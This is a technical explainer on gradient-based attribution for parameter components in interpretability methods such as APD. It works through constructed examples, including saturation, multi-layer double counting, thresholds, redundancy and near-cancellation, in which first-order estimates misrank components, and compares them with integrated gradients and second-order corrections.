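# Gradient-based attribution as a measure of component importance, and how its biases can destabilise training

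## Components, ablation and the gradient estimate

Gradient-based attribution is a family of techniques for estimating how much a part of a neural network matters to the network's output on a given input. The direct method is to remove the part (an ablation), run the network again and compare the two outputs. Running a large network once for each part takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use derivatives to estimate the effect of an ablation instead. One derivative calculation gives estimates for every part at once.

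Gradient-based estimates of importance are mostly used to explain or shrink networks that have already been trained. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses them during training. Its method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), runs a second round of training that splits a trained network's weights into pieces, and each step uses only the pieces with the highest estimates. Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presented a successor method that does not use the estimates, partly on the grounds that their systematic errors bias the training. The strength of that argument depends on what the estimate measures and what it leaves out.

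### Weights, outputs and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a grid of weights, called a weight matrix, and passes on the result, usually after a simple nonlinear step such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and the last layer's numbers are the outputs. A network that recognises handwritten digits might have ten outputs, one per digit. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs suit the task.

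Let $\theta^*$ be the list of all $N$ weights in a trained network, and $f_o(x,\theta^*)$ its $o$-th output on input $x$. The gradient of that output is a list of $N$ rates, one per weight, each measuring how fast the output changes when only that weight changes. If the rate is 2, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02. Software computes all $N$ rates by running the network once from input to output (a forward pass) and then working backwards from the chosen output through the layers (a backward pass). The backward pass takes only a few times as much computation as the forward pass.

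Training computes the gradient of an error measure and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Attribution uses the gradient to predict the effect of changing the weights, without actually changing them.

### Splitting the weights into components

One can treat the $N$ weights as a single vector, a point in a space with $N$ dimensions. A parameter component is another vector in the same space, with an entry for every weight of the network under study, the target model. A decomposition is a set of $C$ components that add up to the target model's weights:

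$$\theta^* = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

The components can overlap. A weight of 5 might be 3 in one component, 4 in another, −2 in a third and 0 in the rest. A component can also be mostly zeros, covering only a few weights in one layer or a small number spread across many layers. Components are given this freedom because the computations inside a network often do not line up with single neurons or single layers. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may lie in several layers, yet on their view a single vector in parameter space implements the fact. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs where the fact plays a role, while removing the whole vector leaves the output unchanged on other inputs.

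That last property is why researchers want to know which components a given input uses. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out in human terms how a network computes its outputs, and a whole network is too much to explain at once. If each input involves only a handful of components, a person can study those and ignore the rest. There is some reason to expect this. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which weights can be idle on an input. A weight matrix may respond only to certain patterns of activation, and when the input produces none of them, the product is zero. Or a ReLU may set a neuron's value to zero, and then the weights feeding that neuron have no further effect.

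A full parameter component takes up as much memory as the network itself. Later methods save memory by working with subcomponents. Each subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, meaning that it can be specified by just two vectors.

A decomposition can have the right sum and still be useless. In an example from Braun and colleagues, all but one of the components are small expert networks, each able to do one of the target model's tasks by some unrelated method. The last component is whatever must be added to make the sum right. On any input a single component reproduces the target model's output, yet we learn nothing from the set about how the target model works. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues also require that the output stay the same when the unused components are removed in any combination, wholly or in part. The set of experts fails this test because removing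 only half of the supposedly unused components leaves one expert plus an arbitrary sum of other weights, which will in general compute nothing sensible.

### Removing a component and running the network again

To ablate component $P_c$, one subtracts it from the weights and repeats the forward pass. The ablation effect on output $o$ is the resulting drop:

$$\Delta_{c,o}(x) = f_o(x,\theta^*) - f_o(x,\theta^*-P_c)$$

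The value is positive if the component was raising the output and negative if it was lowering it. A partial ablation subtracts $tP_c$, with $t$ between 0 and 1.

Scoring each component separately on one input takes $C+1$ forward passes, one with the network intact and one for each component. This is practical for a small model, but it does not establish which components are unused in the strict sense, because two components may do the same job. Removing either one alone then changes nothing, but removing both ruins the output, and only a test of the pair can reveal this. Each of $C$ components can be kept or removed, so there are $2^C$ combinations to try: 1,024 for ten components, and about $1.4\times10^{39}$ for the 130 components that Braun and colleagues trained on one of their toy models. Partial ablations add infinitely many more. Training uses many inputs and changes the components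 after every step, so these tests would have to be repeated for each input and each update.

### The first-order estimate

The way out is a Taylor expansion, the standard device for approximating a smooth function near a point where one knows its value and its derivatives. Applied to the ablated network, it gives

$$f_o(x,\theta^*-P_c) = f_o(x,\theta^*) - \nabla f_o\cdot P_c + \tfrac12 P_c^\top H_o P_c - \dots$$

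Here $\nabla f_o$ is the gradient of output $o$ at the target model's weights. The dot stands for the inner product: multiply each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the component, and add up the $N$ products. $H_o$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the rates of change themselves change. The dots at the end stand for terms of third order and higher. Dropping everything after the first-order term and rearranging leaves

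$$\Delta_{c,o}(x) \approx \nabla f_o\cdot P_c$$

This is the gradient attribution of the component for that output. An ablation moves the weights along a straight line from $\theta^*$ to $\theta^*-P_c$. The estimate uses the slope of the output at the start of the line and assumes that it stays constant. Taylor's approximation is most accurate for small steps, and $P_c$ may not be small.

The estimate is exact when the output changes at a constant rate along the line, so that $f_o(x,\theta^*-tP_c)=a-bt$ for some constants $a$ and $b$. The slope at the start gives $b=\nabla f_o\cdot P_c$, and the drop between $t=0$ and $t=1$ is also $b$. A model that only multiplies its input by one weight matrix meets this condition for every component and every input. A network with ReLUs meets it if the component lies within a single weight matrix and removing it does not push any ReLU's input across zero.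 When the rate is not constant, the discarded terms leave an error whose size and sign depend on how the output curves.

The gradient $\nabla f_o$ is the same for every component, so it takes only one backward pass from output $o$. Each component's estimate then needs only an inner product, with no further run of the network. A model with $d_L$ outputs needs $d_L$ backward passes, however many components there are. To first order, the effect of ablating several components together is the sum of their separate estimates, so $C$ numbers per output are enough to estimate all $2^C$ combinations. Adding the estimates assumes that components never interact, which is false in the example of two components that do the same job.

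Gradient attribution may need only slightly fewer passes than ablating components one at a time. The toy model with 130 components has 100 outputs, so the gradient method takes 100 backward passes per input, while 130 forward passes would have given the single ablation effects exactly. Gradients need far fewer passes when components far outnumber outputs. A language model has an output for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands, so gradients could easily need more passes than ablation. Braun and colleagues were aware of how much computation the method takes and suggested that random-sampling techniques from physics might reduce it to one backward pass.

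### The score in Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

A component has one estimated effect for each output, and APD ranks components by a single number. Braun and colleagues therefore combine the estimates as follows:

$$A_c = \sqrt{\frac{(\nabla f_1\cdot P_c)^2 + (\nabla f_2\cdot P_c)^2 + \dots + (\nabla f_{d_L}\cdot P_c)^2}{d_L}}$$

Each pair of brackets contains the estimate for one output on the input $x$. This estimate is an inner product over every weight in every matrix of the network, with the gradient taken at $\theta^*$. The formula takes the root mean square of the estimates over the $d_L$ outputs, so the result has the same units as the outputs.

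A small linear model makes the steps concrete. Let it have two inputs, two outputs and no nonlinear step, so that the outputs are $Wx$. Split the weight matrix into its two columns:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

On the input $(1,2)$ the outputs are $3\cdot1+1\cdot2=5$ and $1\cdot1-2\cdot2=-3$. Only the top row of $W$ affects the first output, and each weight there changes it at a rate equal to the input number that the weight multiplies. The gradient of the first output is therefore 1 and 2 in the top row and zero in the bottom row. Its inner product with $P_1$ is $1\cdot3+2\cdot0=3$, and with $P_2$ it is $1\cdot0+2\cdot1=2$. The second output has the same gradient moved to the bottom row, which gives 1 for $P_1$ and −4 for $P_2$. The scores follow:

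| Input | Component | Effect on output 1 | Effect on output 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | $P_1$ | 3 | 1 | $\sqrt{(9+1)/2}\approx2.24$ |
| (1, 2) | $P_2$ | 2 | −4 | $\sqrt{(4+16)/2}\approx3.16$ |
| (1, 0) | $P_1$ | 3 | 1 | $\sqrt{(9+1)/2}\approx2.24$ |
| (1, 0) | $P_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating $P_2$ confirms the estimates. On $(1,2)$, the first output drops by 2, from 5 to 3, and the second rises by 4, from −3 to 1. The ranking depends on the input, as it should. $P_2$ ranks first on $(1,2)$ but contributes nothing on $(1,0)$.

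### Choices inside the formula

Subtracting the whole of $P_c$ compares the network with a version in which that component is zero. Zero is a natural baseline for parameter components, because they add up to the network and leaving one out of the sum is the same as setting it to zero. Braun and colleagues call the zero vector a "null mechanism", one that does nothing. Other baselines are possible, though, and they can give different scores. Suppose the second input number in the example were always 2. $P_2$ would then add 2 to the first output and subtract 4 from the second on every input, so two constants could replace it. The component would score 3.16 on every input when measured from zero, but 0 when measured from its own average contribution, because that contribution never varies. Someone rebuilding the network from its components needs to know what $P_2$ contributes, whereas someone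 tracing how information flows from input to output could ignore it. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose an "optimal" ablation and report that it has theoretical and empirical advantages over other kinds for measuring importance.

Squaring removes the sign, so a component that raises an output by 4 gets the same score as one that lowers it by 4. The table shows why squaring is useful. The plain average of 2 and −4 is −1, smaller in size than the average of 3 and 1, so without the squares $P_2$ would look less important than $P_1$ on $(1,2)$ although it moves the outputs further. But squaring also discards information. If one component raises the first output by 3, another lowers it by 3, and neither affects the second output, both score about 2.12, and nothing in the scores shows that removing them together would change nothing. The rule for adding estimates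 over a combination of components works only on the signed numbers, before squaring.

Within the brackets, by contrast, positive and negative terms do cancel. This is correct because all the weights of a component are removed together, so their effects on an output should offset one another. Whether cancelling does harm depends on what is being added. In *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, Payne, Patrick and Fernandez score individual weights and then combine the scores over larger units such as filters or whole models. They warn that positive and negative values can cancel and hide the true effect.

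Averaging over outputs can rank components in the wrong order when a model has many outputs, even if every estimate is exact. With 100 outputs, a component that changes one output by 1 and leaves the others unchanged scores 0.1, which ranks it below a component that changes every output by 0.2 and scores 0.2. This order is wrong if the one large change is what matters for the task.

The formula takes the gradient from the target model, at $\theta^*$, but one could also take it from the component model, at the current sum $P_1+\dots+P_C$ during training. The two gradients are the same once the components add up exactly to the target model's weights. Before then they generally differ, unless the model is linear in its weights like the one above, where the gradient depends only on the input. Braun and colleagues normally used the target model. For their smallest example, which compresses five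 input features into two dimensions, they had to use the component model to get the results they reported, but doing so brought no benefit in other settings. They describe training in that small example as very brittle. Payne and colleagues average gradients over a region of parameter space around the current weights, which makes the score less dependent on the slope at a single point.

### Origins in network pruning

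The idea predates the interest in explaining large networks. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky wanted to trim trained networks by removing units (neurons) they could do without. They saw that the size of a unit's outgoing weights is a poor guide, because the effects of large weights may cancel, or the receiving units may be near saturation, where even a large change in input barely changes the output. So they defined the relevance of unit $i$ as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, which is an ablation effect measured on the error. Computing this takes a full pass through the training data for each unit.

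To avoid those passes they attached to each unit an imaginary gate $\alpha_i$ that multiplies its activity. At $\alpha_i=1$ the unit works normally, and at $\alpha_i=0$ it is gone. Then they assumed that the slope of the error $E$ at 1 holds all the way down to 0:

$$\rho_i = E_{\alpha_i=0}-E_{\alpha_i=1} \approx -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial\alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i=1}$$

The gates are a notational convenience and stay at 1, and a form of backpropagation computes all the derivatives together. The same construction gives APD's inner product. If a gate $\alpha$ is placed on a parameter component $P_c$, the weights become $\theta^*-(1-\alpha)P_c$, and by the chain rule the derivative of output $o$ at $\alpha=1$ is $\nabla f_o\cdot P_c$.

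Mozer and Smolensky compared estimated with measured relevance on a tiny network with four inputs, of which only the first, A, was necessary for a perfect result. Averaged over 100 runs, A had a measured relevance of 5.36 and an estimated relevance of 0.46. The estimates for the other inputs ran from −0.03 to 0.01. The estimate identified the right input but was far below its measured relevance. This was good enough for trimming, because their procedure removes the unit with the lowest score, so only the order of the scores matters. They also kept the sign, so a negative score marks a unit whose removal is estimated to improve the network's performance slightly. The weights were more misleading than the estimate, since the second input had a connection strength of 1.23, against 3.15 for A, but almost no relevance.

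A further experiment showed that the choice of error measure can reverse the ranking of components. The network had one hidden unit for a general rule covering 15 of 16 cases and another for the single exception. When the error was the sum of absolute differences between outputs and targets, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With the more usual squared differences, they were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit higher. The slope of a squared error shrinks towards zero as the output approaches its target, so the 15 regular cases, which the network had learned almost perfectly, contributed almost nothing to the estimate.

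In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, built their method on the same fact about slopes. They too expanded the error in a Taylor series, this time in the individual weights $u_k$. At the end of training the weights sit at a minimum of the error, where the first-order term vanishes. They dropped that term and kept the second-order one. The full matrix of second derivatives had 6.5 million entries even for their network of about 2,600 weights, so they kept only its diagonal, which amounts to assuming that the effects of deleting several weights simply add up. The predicted rise in error from setting weight $u_k$ to zero is then

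$$s_k = \tfrac12\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2$$

where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. On a network that recognised handwritten digits, the predictions agreed well with the measured error until about 800 weights, some 30 per cent, were gone. After that the neglected interactions between weights began to tell, along with terms of higher order. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, went on to use all the second derivatives and reported that the diagonal version often removes the wrong weights.

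APD can use the first-order term that Le Cun and colleagues discarded because it differentiates the network's outputs, whereas they differentiated the error. Consider a model with one weight $u=3$ and output $ux$, with a single training input $x=1$ and target 3, so that the squared error is $(u-3)^2$. Setting the weight to zero raises the error by 9. The first-order estimate of that rise is 0, while the second-order formula gives the exact value, $\tfrac12\cdot2\cdot3^2=9$. Setting the weight to zero also lowers the output by 3, which the first-order estimate predicts exactly. A network's outputs still depend on its weights after training has flattened the error, so the outputs' gradients remain informative. However, APD's score omits the curvature of the outputs, and Bushnaq and colleagues, in arguing for a successor to APD, judged that this kind of first-order approximation is often poor.

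## Calculations that show where the gradient estimate goes wrong

A gradient attribution uses only the slope of the output at the start of an ablation. It overestimates the total drop if the output falls steeply at first and then levels off, and underestimates it if most of the fall comes later. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) contains a plot from a language model in which the change flattened along the way, so the estimate was too high.

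The five cases below are constructed examples, with functions small enough to check on a calculator. Each compares the attribution with the ablation effect and shows whether the order of the components changes. The order matters because APD relies on top-k selection, which keeps the $k$ components with the highest scores. If every score is wrong by the same factor, which is an error of scale, top-k selection still keeps the right components. This is why Mozer and Smolensky's low estimates did no harm. If the factor differs between components, the order can change, producing an error of ranking.

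*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a ranking error in GPT-2, a small language model. The paper studies attribution patching, a version of the estimate that multiplies the gradient by a change in an activation instead of by a piece of the weights. One attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text) ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

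### Saturation

A sigmoid turns any number $u$ into a number between 0 and 1, by the formula $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. It is steep near $u=0$ and almost flat far from it. Take a model with input $x=1$ and output

$$f=\sigma(w_1x)+w_2x,\qquad w_1=8,\quad w_2=0.05$$

Component A is the weight $w_1$, and component B is the weight $w_2$. A supplies 8 to the sigmoid, which then outputs 0.9997. Without A, the sigmoid receives 0 and outputs 0.5, so A's ablation effect is 0.4997. But the slope of the sigmoid at 8 is only 0.000335, and multiplying it by 8 gives an attribution of 0.0027, about 186 times too low. B enters the output linearly, so its attribution and its effect are both 0.05. The attributions therefore rank the components in the wrong order, with B scoring almost 19 times as high as A even though removing A changes the output ten times as much.

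The mismatch grows with the strength of A:

| Input that A supplies | Gradient attribution | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 0.482 |
| 8 | 0.0027 | 0.4997 |

A's attribution peaks when A supplies about 1.5 and then falls, although its effect keeps rising. When A supplies about 4.5, B's attribution overtakes A's. Past the peak, a component scores lower as it determines the output more firmly.

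Saturation can also make the estimate too large. Suppose a sigmoid receives −4 from elsewhere and a component adds 4, bringing the total to 0. The slope there is 0.25, its maximum, so the component's attribution is 0.25 × 4 = 1. Removing the component lowers the sigmoid's output from 0.5 to 0.018, an effect of 0.482. The estimate is about twice the true effect because it assumes a constant slope, while the sigmoid flattens as its input falls to −4.

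Language models contain many functions of this shape. Most of these models are transformers, in which an attention head scores the positions in a text and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that the softmax reduces to a sigmoid when only one position's score varies. They found the linear approximation especially poor when the attention weight is saturated before the change, after it, or both. When Braun and colleagues published APD, they named a saturated softmax as a case in which their attributions would be inaccurate.

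### Components that span several layers

APD allows a component to have weights in several layers, which causes a separate error in the gradient estimate. Consider a two-layer network with one weight per layer, $f=w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, where $w_1=3$, $w_2=2$ and $x=1$, so the output is 6. Suppose one component contains both weights. Ablating it reduces the output to 0, an effect of 6. The gradient is 2 for $w_1$ and 3 for $w_2$, so the attribution is $2\cdot3+3\cdot2=12$, twice the effect of ablation.

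The doubling comes from adding two effects that overlap. Removing $w_1$ alone would cost 6, and so would removing $w_2$ alone, but the output has only 6 to lose. The same thing happens in a ReLU network of any depth without biases (the constants that many networks add to each unit's input). Multiplying every weight by a positive number $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda$ once for each of the $L$ layers:

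$$f(\lambda\theta)=\lambda^L f(\theta)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\lambda$ and setting $\lambda=1$ gives a result known as Euler's theorem:

$$\nabla f(\theta)\cdot\theta = L\,f(\theta)$$

The left side is the attribution of all the weights together. Their ablation effect is $f(\theta)$, because the network outputs zero when all its weights are zero. The attribution is therefore $L$ times the ablation effect, so a ten-layer component that makes up the whole network scores ten times too high. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) gives the same identity with a factor of $L+1$, where $L$ counts only the hidden layers. ReLUs have no derivative at zero, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that the theorem still covers ReLU networks.

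If the other layers are fixed, however, shrinking one layer's whole weight matrix towards zero shrinks the output in proportion, without switching any ReLU on or off. The layer's attribution is therefore $f(\theta)$, which equals its ablation effect. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) applies Euler's theorem to one layer at a time in this way.

If all components span the same layers and their scores are all too high by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. It can change when components differ in depth. Suppose the two-layer network also has a direct connection from input to output with a weight of 9, treated as a separate component. Its effect and its attribution are both 9. The two-layer component has an effect of 6 but an attribution of 12, so it ranks first when it should rank second.

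The overlap is smaller when a component makes up only part of each layer. If it supplies a share $q$ of every weight matrix, its effect is $f\cdot(1-(1-q)^L)$ and its attribution is $f\cdot Lq$. With two layers and a share of a tenth, these are 0.19 and 0.20 of the output. But $q$ has to be measured as a share of the weights in use on the current input. A good decomposition uses only one or a few components on each input, so those components make up nearly all of the network in use, and the overlap is close to its maximum.

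*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same double counting within a single attention step, where the model multiplies two quantities it computed from the same input. In the paper's example, the input is 3, and weights of 4 and 5 turn it into 12 and 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360. The paper's remedy is to divide the gradient by the number of factors. This gives the right answer when a component feeds both factors, but it would halve an already correct score if the component fed only one.

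### Thresholds

In Braun and colleagues' five-feature toy model, $W$ compresses the features and $W^\top$ tries to recover them:

$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$$

In the constructed version used here, $W$ has five columns, one per feature. They are unit vectors in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and every entry of the bias $b$ is −0.29. Five directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other, so a feature that is on also sends a signal of $\cos 72°\approx0.309$ to the outputs of its two neighbours. The bias is there to suppress this interference. Each column is a natural choice of component, and Braun and colleagues treat the columns as the correct decomposition.

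When only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, its own output is $1-0.29=0.71$. Each neighbouring output is $0.309-0.29=0.019$, and the other two are zero. Removing column 1 takes output 1 from 0.71 to 0, an effect of 0.71, but the column's attribution on that output is 2. Part of the excess is the double counting from the last example, since the model uses $W$ twice. The rest comes from the bias. Ablation lowers the output only until the ReLU's input reaches zero, but the estimate is calculated as if the output kept falling.

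The neighbour's column shows the effect of the threshold by itself. The gradient gives column 2 a score of 0.309 on its own output, which is 16 times its ablation effect of 0.019. Column 1's score is less than three times too high. Column 1 still ranks first by both measures, but its lead is much smaller in the scores. When we take the root mean square over all five outputs, as APD does, column 1's true effect is 37 times that of column 2, but its score is only 6.6 times as high. A component that added 0.1 to one output linearly would rank below column 2, even though its effect would be five times as large.

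With two features on, the order of importance can be wrong even within the toy model. When features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, are on, the sum of their vectors points exactly along the vector of feature 2, which lies between them. The model therefore outputs 0.328 for feature 2, which is off, and 0 for features 1 and 3. Only output 2 has an active ReLU, so all the gradient comes from that output.

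| Column | Score from gradients | Score from actual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (on) | 0.138 | 0.346 |
| Feature 2 (off) | 0.276 | 0.147 |
| Feature 3 (on) | 0.138 | 0.346 |

The column of the absent feature ranks first of the three by gradient but last by ablation. This is mainly because removing column 1 frees feature 3 from interference, which raises output 3 from 0 to 0.71. The gradient doesn't reflect this change because the ReLU of output 3 is off at the start and passes no gradient. Gradient-based estimates can therefore overstate a component's importance when ablating it switches a ReLU off, and understate it when ablating it switches a ReLU on.

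The model fails on this input anyway, and such inputs are rare if features are rarely on together. Braun and colleagues suspect that training on the five-feature model was brittle because the features interfere with each other in so narrow a space. The calculation is consistent with that explanation but cannot confirm it.

Thresholds also make scores jump. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10. When the input $x$ is below 10, the product of gradient and input is zero. When $x$ is just above 10, the output is still almost zero, but the product is slightly more than 10. A tiny change in the input can therefore move a component from the bottom of a ranking to the top.

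### Redundancy

Let two components contribute $a=1$ and $b=1$ to an output that cannot exceed 1:

$$f=\min(1,\,a+b)$$

The two components sum to 2, well into the region where the output is flat at 1, so the gradient attribution is 0 for both. Ablating either one leaves a sum of 1 and doesn't change the output, so the single-ablation effects are also 0. Ablating both lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect that both methods miss entirely. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network with the same behaviour to show that gradients and one-at-a-time perturbations both fail in this case.

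This failure affects the ranking because a component that does nothing also scores 0. The best small selection would keep one of the two redundant components, but both have the same score as the idle ones. A component with a linear effect of 0.01 would rank above both.

Edin and colleagues show how attention produces this kind of redundancy. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If the attention score of one of the first two positions drops far enough, the softmax moves its weight to the other, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. The output falls to 0 only if both scores drop far enough for the weight to move to the third position. They compare this to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad of two. Holding back one soldier does not save the prisoner, so testing the soldiers one at a time suggests that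 neither causes the death.

### Near-cancellation

In many networks a component can affect the output by several routes. Suppose a component adds 1.00 directly and also feeds a later layer, which subtracts 0.95, so its ablation effect is 0.05. Suppose also that the direct route is linear but the later layer is slightly nonlinear, and the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −0.855, an error of 10 per cent. The attribution is then $1.00-0.855=0.145$, nearly three times the true effect. A linear component with a true effect of 0.10 would rank below it.

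If the gradient instead overstates the indirect effect by 5.3 per cent, the effects along the two routes cancel exactly and the attribution is 0, so the component appears to have no effect. Kramár and colleagues observe that small errors of this kind can make an estimate orders of magnitude too small, and they designed part of their AtP* method to prevent this.

The absolute error here is small, at 0.095. It can reorder components whose effects are around 0.1, but it cannot lift one of them above a component with an effect of 1. The amount of harm depends on where the selection cut-off falls.

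### Integrated gradients

The attribution is wrong in all five cases because it uses the slope at a single point. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed averaging the slope along a path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the input. They used this average to measure how much each part of the input, such as a pixel, contributes to a network's output. They required that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this test on the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. With a baseline of $x=0$ and an input of $x=2$, the output changes by 1, but the gradient at the input is 0.

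Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and collects the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up exactly to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness.

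Braun and colleagues suggested integrated gradients as a possible improvement to APD. There are two ways to apply them to parameter components, and they give different answers. One is to remove each component gradually along its own path while everything else stays in place. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the result is then exactly the ablation effect, but one forward pass without the component gives the same number more directly.

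The other way uses one path for all components, scaling every weight up together from zero:

$$\mathrm{IG}_c=\int_0^1\nabla f(\alpha\theta^*)\cdot P_c\,d\alpha$$

Each gradient computed along this path is used for every component, so the number of gradients needed does not grow with the number of components. Any biases stay fixed along the path. The table gives the results of using this shared path in the five cases.

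| Case | Component | Ablation effect | Gradient attribution | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | A, which feeds the sigmoid | 0.4997 | 0.0027 | 0.4997 |
| Two layers | Both layers as one component | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Two layers | First layer as its own component | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Threshold, feature 1 on | Column 1, on output 1 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Threshold, feature 1 on | Column 2, on output 2 | 0.019 | 0.309 | 0.0095 |
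| Redundancy | Either component | 0 alone, 1 jointly | 0 | 0.5 |
| Near-cancellation | The component with two routes | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.05 |

Integrated gradients fully corrects the saturation error because its path crosses the steep part of the sigmoid, and component A again ranks above B. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines whether gradients from the unsaturated parts of the path dominate the total. They do in this example, where 96 per cent of the total comes from the first half of the path. The double counting across layers also disappears. The near-cancellation result assumes that no other component affects the later layer.

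When several components share an effect, the shared path divides it between them. If two layers are the components, each gets 3, although removing either one eliminates the full effect of 6. The gradient attribution correctly gave each layer 6. In the threshold case, columns 1 and 2 together produce the small signal on output 2, so column 2 gets half of it.

With features 1 and 3 both on, the shared path still gives the wrong order. On output 2, the absent feature's column gets 0.164 and the two active features' columns get 0.082 each. Outputs 1 and 3 stay at zero along the entire path, so the path never comes near the state in which only column 1 is missing.

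### Why redundancy depends on the path

For $\min(1,a+b)$, raising both components together from 0 to 1 increases the output until each reaches 0.5, after which the output is flat, so each component gets a score of 0.5. Raising $a$ first and then $b$ gives $a$ a score of 1 and $b$ a score of 0, and the opposite order reverses the scores. Raising only one component while the other stays at 1 gives the raised component a score of 0. Completeness holds on every path that starts with both components at 0, so checking that the scores add up to the change in output doesn't show which split is right.

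The choice of path can decide which component gets selected. If a third component contributes 0.6 linearly, the output becomes 1.6. If only one component can be kept, the best choice is $a$ or $b$, either of which preserves an output of 1. Plain gradients and single ablations both give scores of 0, 0 and 0.6, so the third component is selected. Integrated gradients on the shared path give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, which again selects the third component. The path that brings in $a$ before $b$ gives $a$ a score of 1, which leads to the correct selection, but nothing in the function favours that order over its reverse.

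Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry. They argue that two inputs with identical roles and values should receive equal scores, and they presented integrated gradients as the only path method that guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four other sets of axioms that single out the method. Such axioms can justify a fair way of dividing credit, but top-k selection must find a small set of components that reproduces the output, and a fair division does not necessarily reveal that set.

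For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, which sets the minimum. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed from zero to their actual values gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other.

### The cost of following a path

A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at $m$ points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. In the sigmoid example, ten steps of their formula, which takes the gradient at the end of each step, give component A a score of 0.400 instead of 0.4997. It takes about 40 steps to come within 5 per cent. The near-cancellation example needs 38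 steps, and would need 380 if the two routes cancelled to leave 0.005 with the same curvature.

In APD, every step requires one backward pass per output. For the toy model with 100 outputs, 20 steps on the shared path would take 2,000 backward passes per input, far more than the 130 forward passes needed to ablate every component separately. So integrated gradients would lose the computational savings that motivated gradient estimates, at least in a model this small. In larger models, the shared path is worthwhile only when the number of components greatly exceeds the number of outputs times the number of steps.

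Zhang and Wang report that, for language models with 8 billion parameters or more, ten-step integrated gradients with a separate path for each attention head takes about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. Their alternative needs less computation. It adds the second-order term of the Taylor series, which they identify as the largest part of the error in attribution patching. For a parameter component $P_c$, this means subtracting $\tfrac12P_c^\top H_oP_c$ from the attribution, where $H_o$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The full matrix isn't needed, because a second backward pass gives the product $H_oP_c$, and the inner product of that with $P_c$ gives $P_c^\top H_oP_c$.

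The second-order correction fixes some of the constructed cases but not others. It gives the exact answer for the two-layer component, $12-6=6$, and for the near-cancellation example, which has no terms above second order. For a component that fills three layers, it changes the estimate from three times the effect to zero. For one that fills four layers, the corrected estimate is minus two times the effect. Both are wrong because the terms the correction leaves out are large. In the saturation case, it raises the score from 0.0027 to only 0.013, since the curvature at 8 is almost as small as the slope. It changes nothing for redundancy or for column 2 in the one-feature threshold case, where the second derivatives are zero.

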